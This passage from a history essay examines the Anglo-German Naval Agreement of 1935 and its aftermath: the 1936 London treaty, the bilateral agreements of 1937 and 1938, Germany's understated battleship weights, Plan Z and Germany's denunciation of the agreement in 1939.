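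France and Italy drew closer that same month. On 27 June their chiefs of staff, General Maurice Gamelin and Marshal Pietro Badoglio, signed an agreement on how their armies would cooperate against a German attack. The two countries had been discussing military cooperation since before the naval agreement, so Britain's action did not cause the pact, but it gave France another reason to want Italian help. The pact, signed nine days after Britain supposedly destroyed the Stresa Front, was a firmer military commitment than anything France or Italy had obtained from Britain at Stresa.

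Mussolini's plan to conquer Ethiopia, also called Abyssinia, was a deeper weakness in the front. He gave secret orders to prepare the conquest at the end of December 1934, and Italian troops were sailing for East Africa by February 1935, before the naval agreement. These dates do not support some accounts' claim that he had held back to avoid offending his partners and went ahead because he felt betrayed by the agreement. At Stresa the leaders left the subject aside. Italy seems to have concluded that it would have a free hand, while Britain believed it had made its opposition clear. Anger at the naval agreement may have made Mussolini less willing to compromise when Eden visited Rome in late June with an offer of territory, but his preparations were well advanced by then.

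The agreement may have done more harm through its effect on France. The New Republic argued before the invasion that the French had supported Britain's efforts to restrain Italy because they feared Hitler might move against Austria if the Italian army was tied up in Africa, not out of sympathy for Ethiopia. According to the magazine, the French were so angry about the naval agreement that they were forgetting this danger. Its account of the French mood fits Eden's telegram, but France also had a strategic reason to avoid a quarrel with Italy, whose friendship it needed to keep its Alpine border quiet and to move warships north.

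Some historians think the agreement strengthened Britain's position against Italy over Ethiopia. Szudarek cites Reynolds Salerno's *Multilateral Strategy and Diplomacy* (1994) for this view. If Britain could rely on a limit to the German fleet, it could send more ships to the Mediterranean, as it did in September 1935. But Germany's fleet was still small that autumn, even without the agreement, so the limit freed few British ships. French ports and naval support would have helped Britain more in a war with Italy, and the agreement had made France less willing to offer them. Laval promised support in October only after considerable hesitation.

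Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October. Within days the League found that Italy had broken its Covenant, and in November most members began economic sanctions, which did not include oil. Britain and France were now enforcing sanctions against the country they had counted on to help contain Germany. This conflict would have arisen even without the naval agreement, because Britain could have kept Italy as a partner only by accepting the invasion or abandoning its commitment to the League.

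Hoare and Laval tried to avoid the choice. In December they drew up a plan that would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia in return for peace. French newspapers published it, the British public reacted with outrage, and Hoare resigned on 18 December. The plan is evidence against the view that the front was already beyond repair in June, since Britain and France were still willing to make large concessions in December to win Italy back. Its failure left sanctions in place and no settlement in prospect.

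Mussolini then moved towards Germany. On 6 January 1936 he told the German ambassador in Rome, Ulrich von Hassell, that he would not object to Austria becoming a German satellite if it remained formally independent. Austrian independence had mattered more to Italy than to either of its Stresa partners. On 22 February Mussolini agreed that Italy would not honour its obligations under the Locarno treaty if Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. By then Italy had abandoned the two commitments that made it useful against Germany. The quarrel over Ethiopia explains this change far better than the naval agreement, which Italy had greeted with reservations eight months earlier.

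German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March 1936, a move Hitler blamed on France's pact with the Soviet Union. Britain refused to support the use of force, and France did not use it alone. Simon had distinguished between imposed and negotiated treaties, and the naval agreement fitted that distinction because Britain gave up limits that the victors had imposed. But by entering the Rhineland, Germany also broke Locarno, a treaty it had negotiated, and Britain again chose to talk.

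## Rebuilding a wider treaty system through separate agreements, 1935 to 1938

When Hoare signed the 1935 agreement, he described it as preparation for a general conference on naval limits. The conference met in London that December, and by the end of 1938 every major naval power except Japan had accepted common rules on the size of warships. This is the best evidence that the British claim was more than an excuse, which critics had reason to doubt because Britain had just dealt with Germany alone. But the new rules were much looser than the old ones, and Germany and the Soviet Union accepted them only with exemptions.

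### The second London conference

The five Washington powers opened the conference on 9 December 1935. Japan, which had already given notice to leave the Washington treaty, demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum tonnage for every power. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, explained to a Senate committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* why the delegation could not accept this. The ratio of 5:5:3 between the United States, Britain and Japan would have become 5:5:5 or 3:3:3. Britain and the United States had to spread their ships over several oceans, while Japan could keep its fleet in the western Pacific, so equal totals would have made Japan the stronger power there. Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936.

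The Admiralty had hoped that a limit on Germany's navy would help bring Japan to a conference. Japan attended, but the German limit gave it no reason to accept limits on its own navy.

Japan was one of several obstacles to a new limit on total tonnage. According to Davis, every power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to continue the existing limits and ratios. France had said in June 1935 that the Anglo-German agreement freed it from those limits and ratios, so the agreement may have hardened French opposition. But France had already stayed out of the category limits in 1930, and Britain had given up on ratios before it signed with Germany. Britain had wanted the powers to declare their planned fleets instead, but the conference did not produce those declarations.

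On 25 March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a more modest treaty that was to run until the end of 1942. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed alongside Britain. Italy had taken part in the talks but would not sign while the League's sanctions over Ethiopia were in force.

### Limits on ships instead of fleets

The treaty restricted the size and guns of each new ship but set no quantitative limits. The table shows these restrictions, based on the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

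| Type of ship | Largest displacement (tons) | Largest gun (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if a Washington power refused the lower limit |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 | 6.1 |
| Cruiser laid down before 1943 | 8,000 | 6.1 |
| Submarine | 2,000 | 5.1 |

The cruiser limits amounted to a holiday in building heavy cruisers.

Another clause ruled out copies of the *Deutschland*. Until 1943 no party could lay down a ship of between 8,000 and 17,500 tons with guns above 8 inches, but Germany was not a party.

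The 14-inch gun limit for capital ships did not last. All five Washington powers had to accept it by 1 April 1937, or the maximum would return to 16 inches, and Japan refused. Britain had already laid down two battleships with 14-inch guns that January, and it kept that calibre for all five ships of the class. The United States switched its new ships to 16-inch guns.

The parties agreed to tell one another what they were going to build, in place of limits on total tonnage. In the first four months of each year, every government had to send the others a list of the warships in its annual programme, with the calibre of each ship's largest gun. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send fuller details, including the ship's displacement, length, beam, draught, horsepower, speed, fuel and armament. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to wait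 another four months. Within a month of finishing the ship, it had to send the details again.

This gave the other parties time to alter their own plans, since a battleship took several years to build. It also made it harder for a government to understate a ship's displacement, because naval architects can estimate weight from length, beam and draught, so the government would have to falsify other figures too. But the treaty provided no inspectors, and the recipients had to keep the information confidential until the government that supplied it published it.

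### The escape clauses

Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a capital ship, carrier or submarine that broke the limits, any party could exceed those limits as far as it thought its security required. That party had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties would then consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, each party could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

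Article 25 covered capital ships, which the similar 1930 clause had left out, and added a period for negotiation. But it meant that one large ship under construction in a country outside the treaty could release every party from the rules.

The heavy cruiser holiday was easier to end. A party could build heavy cruisers again if it judged that any other power's cruiser construction materially affected its security. It had to give its reasons, but the other parties could not refuse, and they gained the same right.

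A further clause allowed a party to respond to any other change of circumstances by departing from its building programme for the current year, though not from the limits on size. A rival's construction within the treaty did not count as such a change. A party at war could suspend any of its obligations. Under the treaty, a government could double the number of battleships in its next annual programme, provided that each ship was within the size limits and the other parties had four months' notice.

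Davis, who was asking senators to approve the new treaty, presented this flexibility as a strength. He argued that rigidity had brought down the Washington treaty and that a looser one might last longer. His account of the old treaty is generous, because Japan had also objected to its inferior ratio. But after January 1936 the choice was between the new treaty and none, and he could fairly say that "we have nothing to lose in trying it out".

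### Why Germany did not sign

Germany could have accepted these terms. A treaty without tonnage totals left it free to build up to 35 percent, which was its condition in the 1935 agreement. But Germany could not join, because Article 31 allowed only countries that had signed the 1930 treaty to accede later. The countries that could still join were Japan, Italy, and the dominions of South Africa and the Irish Free State.

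The usual explanation is that France would not sign a naval treaty with Germany. Signing would have implied that France accepted the naval rearmament it had called illegal nine months earlier. The German march into the Rhineland, eighteen days before the signing, made a joint signature even harder. The accession clause fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the clause also excluded the Soviet Union and every smaller navy.

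If the explanation is right, the 1935 agreement gave Germany a recognised fleet, and so a reason to accept further rules, but it also gave France a reason to keep Germany out of the treaty that contained those rules. Britain responded by extending the rules through more bilateral agreements.

### The German agreement of July 1937

On 17 July 1937 Britain signed separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany would sign only if the Soviet Union accepted similar limits, according to a report in Papers Past. The German text, held in the United Nations treaty collection, therefore provided that the two agreements would take effect at the same time, and both did on 4 November 1937.

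The German agreement copied most of the 1936 treaty, including its size limits, its end date and its requirement to report building plans. The 1935 agreement had not required Germany to report its plans. Germany also accepted the ban on heavily gunned ships of 8,000 to 17,500 tons, so it could not lay down another *Deutschland* before 1943.

An attached declaration clarified some of the vague language of 1935. Germany could exceed its ratio when its tonnage did not divide evenly into whole ships, but by no more than half the weight of the largest capital ship allowed (a limit of 17,500 tons at the time) and for no more than ten years. The two governments had to agree in advance on any transfer of tonnage between categories. The declaration did not change the submarine clause.

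Germany also agreed in principle that its cruiser and destroyer fleets would include about the same proportion of old ships as Britain's. This partly answered the complaint about Germany's brand-new navy. But the promise did not cover battleships, and Germany could depart from it if, for example, other European powers built more heavily.

Its main exemption concerned heavy cruisers. The 35 percent ratio entitled Germany to five, but in a letter attached to the agreement, Eden revealed that the Germans had promised in June 1935 to build only three if no other power laid down any more. The published notes of 1935 omitted this promise, and *Naval Agreements*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, called it a secret pledge.

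The Soviet Union then decided to build seven cruisers with 7.1-inch guns. At 8,000 tons they were within the new weight limit, but their guns made them heavy cruisers. When Britain passed on the news, Germany replied that it could no longer forgo its fourth and fifth ships, and Britain agreed that the promise had lapsed. The new agreement let either government build heavy cruisers after notifying the other, without having to show a threat to its security. Germany said it would not use this freedom unless special circumstances forced it to. That assurance meant little if Germany was going to lay down the two ships soon, as predicted in a press report written shortly before the signing and held by the National Library of New Zealand.

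### Soviet freedom in the Far East

The Soviet Union had its own reason for wanting the larger guns. According to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Naval Treaty Signed* (1937), Britain allowed them in view of Japanese cruiser development. A Japanese programme thus led to Soviet cruisers, which in turn released Germany from a promise about ships in the North Sea and the Baltic.

The Soviet government also wanted its Far Eastern fleet exempt from all the rules, because Japan, its likely enemy there, had accepted none. This demand was among the hardest points in the talks, and Germany opposed it for a long time. The clause printed in Papers Past was a compromise. It exempted the fleet from the limits until the Soviet Union and Japan made their own agreement, but the Soviet Union promised not to exceed the limits there unless Japan or another power in the region did so first. It would then have to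 notify Britain before laying down an oversized ship, and it could not move that ship to the Baltic or the Black Sea.

The Soviet Union also gained an exemption from reporting warships that it built and used in the Far East, according to the United Press Association's *Naval Treaties*. This made the promise about their size hard to check.

The ban on moving ships met the obvious German concern, but the German agreement contained a stronger protection. Its version of Article 25 applied when a power "not a party to the present Agreement" built an oversized ship. Only Britain and Germany were parties, so an oversized ship built by the Soviet Union, the United States or France would have given Germany grounds to exceed the limits, even if another agreement permitted the ship. If Japan had built such a ship and the Soviet Union had matched it at Vladivostok, Germany could have claimed the right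 to respond in Europe after three months of consultation with Britain.

The separate agreements also limited who could see Germany's building plans. Germany sent them to Britain, which had to keep them confidential unless Germany published them. The only exception was a decision to build heavy cruisers, which Britain could report in confidence to its other treaty partners. France had more to fear from German ships than any other signatory of the 1936 treaty, but it gained no right to see the German figures. The Soviet Union gained no such right either, although its agreement with Britain and Germany's agreement with Britain each depended on the other.

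Only Britain was a party to all the agreements and received notices under each. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, rejects the idea of a British naval decline and points to the Admiralty's efforts to hamper the rise of other navies. The 1937 agreements fit that account well. They discouraged new types of ship that would have made British ones obsolete and gave Britain early warning of rival designs, while the Royal Navy remained free to build as many ships as the country could afford.

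### Poland, the Scandinavian states and Italy

Poland signed a similar agreement with Britain on 27 April 1938. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden followed on 21 December, according to Maiolo's *Naval Armaments Diplomacy in Northern Waters*. Britain had not consulted any of these countries in June 1935.

None of these navies could threaten Britain. But under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, an oversized ship ordered by any country outside the treaty, however small its fleet, could have released the parties from its limits. Each new signature removed one possible cause of such a release.

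The Scandinavian countries relied on small, slow, heavily gunned ships for coast defence. The 1936 treaty had already allowed for these by putting capital ships of 8,000 tons or less in a separate class, exempt from the 17,500-ton minimum. Their main guns had to have a calibre of at least 10 inches. Finland's two modern coast-defence ships carried guns of that size, so a country could accept the common limits and still build ships of this type.

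Italy acceded to the 1936 treaty itself on 2 December 1938. Japan was then the only large naval power outside the new rules.

### Battleships of 45,000 tons

By then Japan had forced a change in the most important of these agreements. In late 1937 reports reached London and Washington that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for an assurance that it was not. Japan declined, arguing that limits on the size of ships were of little use without limits on their number.

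The three governments notified one another on 31 March that they meant to use Article 25. On 30 June, when the three months had run out, they signed a protocol that raised the capital ship limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other continental European power went higher.

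Japan's refusal to answer set off the increase. Article 25 referred to an actual ship that broke the limits, and the three governments could not prove that one existed. Their suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. At more than 60,000 tons and with 18.1-inch guns, it far exceeded even the new limit.

Britain also had to amend its bilateral agreements. Hoerber dates the German protocol to 30 June, the same day as the main one, and the Soviet Union signed on 6 July, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938). Germany gained the right to build larger battleships because of a Japanese programme. It could also temporarily exceed its 35 percent ratio by 22,500 tons instead of 17,500, because the 1937 declaration tied this margin to the size of the largest permitted capital ship. The *Bismarck*, which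 Germany had declared at 35,000 tons and was secretly building to well over 40,000, would have been legal under the new limit.

### A system made of exceptions

The events of 1938 can support either view of these agreements. The procedure worked as intended, since the parties gave notice, consulted and agreed on a new common limit, although each could have abandoned limits altogether. But the limit rose by more than a quarter within a year of taking effect, and the ship that caused the increase still exceeded the new limit.

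The treaty system worked for some purposes. Governments that distrusted one another accepted the same definitions and maximum sizes, and most agreed to report their plans in advance. Britain got Germany to agree to all this without conceding anything more on the ratio. The agreements after 1935 also support Hoerber's view that British policy was consistent.

The exceptions mattered because they were linked. Japan's refusal to take part justified the Soviet exemptions, and the Soviet cruisers justified a German one. Each additional agreement widened the system but also added a government whose shipbuilding could give others a reason to depart from the rules. A single treaty would not have solved the problem of Japan, but it would have given France and the Soviet Union a right to see the German building plans and a place in any discussion of German exemptions.

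The larger weakness was the loss of quantitative limits, which the 1935 agreement did little to cause. When the Washington and London treaties expired at the end of 1936, Germany became the only major naval power with a limit on its total tonnage, and even that limit now rose with the British fleet. Britain laid down five battleships of 35,000 tons each in 1937. Unless Britain scrapped old ships to offset them, these ships alone would allow Germany another 61,250 tons.

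## What Germany built, concealed and renounced, 1935 to 1939

When Germany renounced the 1935 agreement in April 1939, it had five modern capital ships in service. Together they weighed about 99,500 tons, a little over half of the 183,750 tons it was allowed, which was 35 percent of the Washington ceiling. Germany had understated the weight of all five, and of the two battleships it was still building.

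The table compares the declared weights with the actual ones, which come from a list by Hoerber.

| Ship | Entered service | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Difference (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland* | April 1933 | 10,000 | 11,700 | 1,700 |
| *Admiral Scheer* | November 1934 | 10,000 | 12,100 | 2,100 |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | January 1936 | 10,000 | 12,100 | 2,100 |
| *Gneisenau* | May 1938 | 26,000 | 31,800 | 5,800 |
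| *Scharnhorst* | January 1939 | 26,000 | 31,800 | 5,800 |
| *Bismarck* | 1940 or 1941 | 35,000 | 41,700 | 6,700 |
| *Tirpitz* | 1940 or 1941 | 35,000 | 42,900 | 7,900 |
| Total | | 152,000 | 184,100 | 32,100 |

At their actual weights, the seven ships exceed the allowance by 350 tons, which is less than the uncertainty about any one ship's weight. At Raeder's trial at Nuremberg in 1946, his lawyer used slightly lower figures, 34,000 tons for the three armoured ships and 146,000 for the four battleships. That put Germany 3,750 tons under the limit, according to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946). Germany would have been about 18,000 tons over the smaller allowance that Eyres-Monsell had stated in the Commons. But the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* entered service after the agreement had ended, so Germany never had all seven ships in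 service while the limit applied.

Germany's allowance was also rising with the British fleet. According to the British memorandum in World War II Database, Britain sent Germany forecasts of British naval strength at the end of 1942 and 1943 so that Germany could plan to use its full quota. If Britain had kept its 474,750 tons of existing capital ships and added the five battleships it began in 1937, Germany could have had about 227,400 tons, enough for all seven ships at their true weight and its two battleships from before the First World War.

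Germany therefore had little need to lie about these ships to stay within its total. The false figures would have helped more with an eighth ship. On the declared weights and the original allowance, Germany had 31,750 tons left, enough under the 1937 rounding rule to start a ship of 35,000 tons, but on the true weights it would have had to wait for the British fleet to grow.

### How the navy falsified the figures

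On 13 November 1935 Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, gave the Admiralty details of the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. According to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), he reported that each ship was 226 metres long at the waterline and 30 metres wide, with a standard displacement of 26,000 tons. The length and width were correct.

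A German navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 listed the true sizes of German battleships beside the sizes Germany had reported. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read it out on 27 November 1945, in a translation that put the excess at 20 percent (PHDN (1945)). The full table, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), shows that the navy had falsified the draught (the depth of hull below the waterline) as well as the weight. The *Scharnhorst* drew 8.55 metres, but Germany had reported 7.50. For the *Bismarck*, which the navy then called "F", the true figure was 8.69 metres and the reported figure was 7.90.

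Draught was the easiest dimension to falsify. An observer can estimate a ship's length and width from a photograph, but its draught is hidden under water and changes with the load of fuel and stores. The German navy evaded the reporting rules of 1936 and 1937, which covered dimensions as well as weight, by falsifying both. Its figures were still slightly inconsistent. The declared draught of the *Scharnhorst* was 12 percent below the real one and the declared weight was 17 percent below, so the declared ship would have needed a slimmer hull than the one Germany was building.

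The memorandum also covered a new battleship design, "H", with a true displacement of 56,200 tons. The staff listed three weights that Germany might declare for it (46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons), each with a matching draught. One office advised against declaring more than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. All three weights exceeded the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships then in force, so the navy evidently expected the limit to rise. Four months later it rose to 45,000 tons, which the design's true displacement still exceeded by a quarter.

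Raeder admitted the violation at Nuremberg but said that it had come about gradually. Germany would have few battleships, so the navy wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible and added bulkheads, the internal walls that limit flooding. German designers had not built large warships for years and had to keep amending their plans. He said the navy had reported the original design weights but not the later increases.

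This may explain part of the excess in the first four battleships, but not why the navy was choosing false weights for the "H" design before it had laid down any ship of that type. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, a British prosecutor, asked Raeder why Germany had not simply told Britain that its ships had come out heavier for defensive reasons. Raeder answered, "I cannot tell you that today." He added that the advice about an arms race concerned future ships, and that the navy had not wanted to seem to be increasing its ships' offensive power.

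The secrecy had begun before the agreement. Germany ordered the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* as two more armoured ships, and in June 1934 Raeder discussed a much larger design with Hitler. He testified that Hitler at first approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons, to avoid upsetting the talks he hoped to have with Britain. Both men knew that a third gun turret would bring the ships to 25,000 or 26,000 tons. In his note of the conversation, Raeder also wrote that the fleet must later develop *gegen England*. He told the court that this meant keeping pace with British designs, but Maxwell-Fyfe insisted on the ordinary meaning, "against England".

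Germany's deception brought different gains for the two classes. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* broke no size limit even at their true weight, because Germany accepted no limit until November 1937, and that limit was 35,000 tons. Understating their weight saved 11,600 tons of quota and drew less attention to them. The *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* exceeded 35,000 tons. The limit rose to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, which made their true weight acceptable, and Raeder's lawyer argued that this had settled the matter. Germany still did not correct the figures, although by then doing so would only have used up quota and caused embarrassment.

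### What the Admiralty believed

The Admiralty's chief ship designer, the Director of Naval Construction, noticed the *Bismarck*'s wide beam and shallow draught. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he concluded that Germany meant the ship mainly for the Baltic, where it would face the Soviet navy, and some senior officers agreed. His inference was reasonable, and Raeder gave another innocent explanation for the shallow draught when he testified that German designers made their ships wide because the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade were too shallow for deep hulls.

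The conclusion also fit what British officials already believed. Craigie had supported the 35 percent ratio partly because he thought Germany wanted control of the Baltic, and a ship apparently designed for that sea seemed to confirm his view.

By early 1937 some officers in the Naval Intelligence Division suspected that Germany was lying about its new battleship. They thought it was heavier and had a deeper draught than Germany had declared, with bigger guns and enough range to raid the oceans. The suspicion was correct, but Weapons and Warfare describes it as politically inconvenient when the government was trying to conciliate Hitler. Maiolo's *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996), a study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy, takes its title from a quotation expressing a similar suspicion.

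Britain had other reasons not to raise the matter. It had no right to inspect German yards and could not prove what the ship weighed. An open accusation might have ended the agreement, which the Admiralty valued, and damaged the wider system of naval limits. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty allowed its members to exceed those limits if a country outside the treaty built oversized ships. Until the limit rose in June 1938, proof that the *Bismarck* weighed 41,700 tons would have let Britain, France and the United States abandon the 35,000-ton limit that Britain had worked to preserve.

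It is therefore hard to say how far the Admiralty missed the deception and how far it tolerated it. The designers seem to have been honestly mistaken. Senior officers who heard the warnings had a weak case and a strong interest in not pressing it, but that does not show they knew. The practical harm was probably limited to the quality of individual ships. Britain laid down its first two 35,000-ton battleships in January 1937, at about the time the doubts arose, so it had settled their design before anyone could have acted on those doubts.

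### The balanced fleet

The Admiralty wanted the category limits because it thought the types of ship Germany built mattered as much as their total weight. In December 1934 Captain Edward King, the director of its Plans Division, concluded that the German fleet most dangerous to Britain would be a commerce-raiding one, with armoured ships, cruisers and submarines working together in groups. The least dangerous would be a balanced fleet, a small copy of the Royal Navy, because Britain would have many more ships of each type.

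Commander Hellmuth Heye of the German navy reached the same conclusion in May 1938, when the navy began planning for war with Britain. He judged that a balanced fleet had no realistic chance of defeating the Royal Navy. He recommended submarines, light cruisers and armoured ships, and criticised the building priorities that the agreement had encouraged. In his 1998 book on the two navies, Maiolo agrees that a raiding fleet offered Germany its best chance and that Britain benefited because Germany did not build one in the 1930s.

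King and Heye wrote for opposing navies, so their shared view of which fleet was more dangerous is stronger evidence than either opinion alone. It is less certain that the 1935 naval agreement caused Germany to build the less dangerous one.

Germany's change from armoured ships to battleships, the change the Admiralty wanted most, began before June 1935. Raeder said he modelled the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* on the French *Dunkerque* class. For the *Bismarck*, the navy first considered guns to match the newest British battleships, then chose 15-inch guns because France was putting them in the *Richelieu*. The dates support Raeder's account, since he was discussing the larger design with Hitler a year before Britain accepted the ratio, although he had an obvious motive for naming France because the prosecution accused him of arming against Britain. The prospect of an agreement may have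 helped, because it would make such ships legal.

The submarine limit did not hold Germany back for most of the period either. A press report of 3 January 1939, Papers Past's *German Naval Plans*, cited a German naval almanac that listed 43 German submarines totalling 16,445 tons. The report put British submarine tonnage at about 70,000, which would have allowed Germany 31,500 tons at 45 percent. Another 28 German boats were under construction. If they averaged 500 tons, the total would have reached about 30,400, just under the limit. The limit was therefore only beginning to restrict Germany when the German government announced that it wanted more tonnage.

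However, the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, held by PHDN, quotes two German naval historians, Assmann and Gladisch, who thought Germany had probably followed the treaty least closely in building submarines. It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether Germany built too many submarines, started them too early or failed to report them. Judging by the almanac's figures, building too many is the least likely of the three.

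Shortages kept the German fleet small. The navy came third in the allocation of steel and other metals, after the army and the air force, and it lacked building slips, skilled workers and foreign currency for raw materials. British and German experts both estimated that Germany could not reach 35 percent before 1942. But the shortages do not explain why Germany put so much of what it had into battleships. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* cost close to 150 million Reichsmarks each, and the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* nearly 250 million each. For that money Germany could have built more than a hundred additional submarines of the type it later used most in the Atlantic.

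A programme of that size would have gone well over the 45 percent limit, but the agreement was only a weak obstacle, since Germany could claim parity by giving notice and holding a discussion. The limits on other types were firmer. Germany had tonnage for only five heavy cruisers, and from November 1937 it could not lay down another ship like the *Deutschland*.

Hitler's preferences seem to have mattered more than the agreement's category limits. After Heye's study, senior naval officers argued for a raiding fleet, but Hitler overruled them because he wanted the prestige of battleships. He made the same choice that winter, when he approved a building plan that ignored the agreement's limits. If Germany had kept to a balanced fleet because of the limits, he should have moved away from one once he stopped respecting them. The category limits probably reinforced a decision that German leaders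 were making for other reasons.

Britain's confidence may also have weakened its preparations for submarine warfare. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981) says the Admiralty's greatest error was waiting until 1939 to begin substantially increasing its anti-submarine forces. In 1938 the naval writer Russell Grenfell had warned that Britain was building far more battleships and heavy cruisers than it needed in European waters. The Admiralty's trust in its detection equipment explains the delay more directly, but a navy that expected to fight a smaller version of itself also had less reason to prepare for a campaign against merchant ships.

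### The submarine notice of December 1938

By 1938 German leaders were using the agreement mainly as a threat. In November 1937 Hitler had told Lord Halifax, who became Foreign Secretary the following February, that it was the only part of Anglo-German relations that nobody had wrecked. On 16 April 1938 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told the British ambassador that Germany had been wrong to conclude the agreement without getting anything in return, and that it would expand its fleet to 100 percent of Britain's if Britain remained hostile.

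The Admiralty and the Foreign Office called this "clearly bluff". They wrote that Germany could perhaps reach 35 percent by 1942 but was unlikely to go much beyond it in the next few years, given its shortages and Britain's own programme. They still wanted to keep Germany from renouncing the naval agreement, which would leave Britain uncertain of German intentions. They also found it hard to imagine any general understanding with Germany if that happened.

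In December 1938 Germany gave notice that it would use its rights to build up to parity in submarines and to finish two cruisers, K and L, with 8-inch guns instead of 6-inch ones. Hoerber's references date the communication to 10 December and the British answer to 14 December. Geoffrey Shakespeare, a junior Admiralty minister, told the Commons that Britain had received the notice on 13 December (Hansard (1939)).

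Both steps were legal. The cruisers would be Germany's fourth and fifth heavy ones, which it had been free to build since 1937 as long as it notified Britain first. On the submarines, Britain could ask only for the "friendly discussion" that the 1935 notes promised. Halifax told the German ambassador that he regarded it as a test of German sincerity. Britain also informed its nine other partners in the naval treaties, including the United States and Finland.

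Vice-Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the deputy chief of the Naval Staff, led a mission to Berlin for talks on 30 December. The official statement described "a most friendly atmosphere", but the British privately concluded that the Germans did not want the talks to succeed. Germany later confirmed both decisions and conceded only that the increase in submarines would be gradual.

Germany gave inconsistent reasons. The December communication cited a Soviet threat, according to Hoerber's notes, but in Berlin Raeder reportedly told Cunningham that the Soviet navy had not influenced the decision. He blamed Britain's refusal to slow its own rearmament, together with American hostility and building plans, according to Papers Past's *Reasons for German Naval Activity*. Göring's newspaper, the *National Zeitung*, again cited the 160 Soviet submarines. Shakespeare told the Commons on 8 February 1939 that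 Germany had no particular country in mind and simply wanted the full benefit of the treaty.

A. V. Alexander, a Labour member, asked whether the Admiralty doubted that the extra submarines could only be aimed at Britain and France. Shakespeare answered that Germany was using a treaty right and that the Admiralty did not regard this as a threat to anyone. The government had granted that right in 1935 and could hardly call its use a breach, but Shakespeare was now defending a step that his own navy had just tried to prevent.

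Shakespeare also pointed out that Germany's total tonnage limit remained at 35 percent. In theory, Germany would have to give up other ships to make room for the submarines, about 38,500 tons if the British figure was 70,000. But its fleet was so far below the limit that it did not have to give up any, and the main safeguard in the submarine clause could work only when the fleet was close to that limit.

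### Plan Z

The German navy was already planning beyond the agreement. In December 1937 Hitler ordered the navy to begin six battleships with 16-inch guns. In September 1938 Admiral Rolf Carls, the fleet commander, commented on a draft study of war with Britain. He wrote, in comments printed by the Nuremberg Trials Project, that Germany could become a world power only at British and French expense. War with Britain, he added, would also mean war with its empire, with France and probably with the Soviet Union.

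Raeder wanted to prepare for such a war with armoured ships, cruisers and submarines that would attack trade, while a smaller number of battleships operated in the North Sea. Hitler rejected this and insisted on the six new battleships. On 27 January 1939 he approved Plan Z and gave it priority over all other industrial projects. The navy was to complete the plan by 1948. It still included many raiders, as Raeder had wanted.

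Six "H" battleships of the 1938 design, at 56,200 tons each, would have totalled 337,200 tons. With the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau*, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*, Germany would have had about 485,000 tons of battleships alone, more than Britain's whole capital ship fleet at the end of 1936. The Royal Navy could not plausibly have grown enough to bring that total within the agreement's 35 percent limit.

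It is doubtful that Germany could have completed the plan, which would have cost 33 billion Reichsmarks over nine years. By 1948 the navy would have needed about 6 million tons of fuel a year, when planners expected the whole German economy to produce less than 2 million tons of oil and 1.34 million tons of diesel fuel. Even so, Hitler's approval of the plan in January 1939 shows that he did not intend to keep to the 35 percent limit. Three days later, the Admiralty approved plans for a war against Germany and Italy together, according to an account of the naval war at ibiblio.

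### The denunciation and the British reply

In March 1939 Germany occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia, and on 31 March Britain promised to support Poland if its independence was threatened. The next day, in a speech at Wilhelmshaven, Hitler threatened to end the naval agreement. He announced its end to the Reichstag on 28 April. Germany's memorandum to Britain is dated 27 April.

In that memorandum the German Government presented the 1935 ratio as half of a political bargain. Germany's recognition of Britain's priority at sea was "naturally conditional" on a British policy that would keep relations friendly, and the German Government claimed that both sides had said so when they concluded the agreement. It argued that Britain now held that it must oppose Germany in any European war, even one that did not touch British interests, and that this "encirclement policy" had removed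 the basis of the agreement. It said that the duty to exchange building information, which depended on trust, had lapsed as well, but that Germany would keep to the limits on the size and guns of individual ships.

Britain replied on 23 June. It denied being hostile to Germany in all circumstances, since its guarantees would apply only if Germany attacked the countries concerned. But its main argument was based on the wording of the notes. Hoare and Ribbentrop had both described the agreement as permanent and as a step towards a general naval treaty, and neither note contained a political condition. The only ground for a general revision was abnormal building by other powers, and Germany did not claim that this had happened. Britain added that even if Germany meant that the agreement had lapsed, it should have consulted Britain first.

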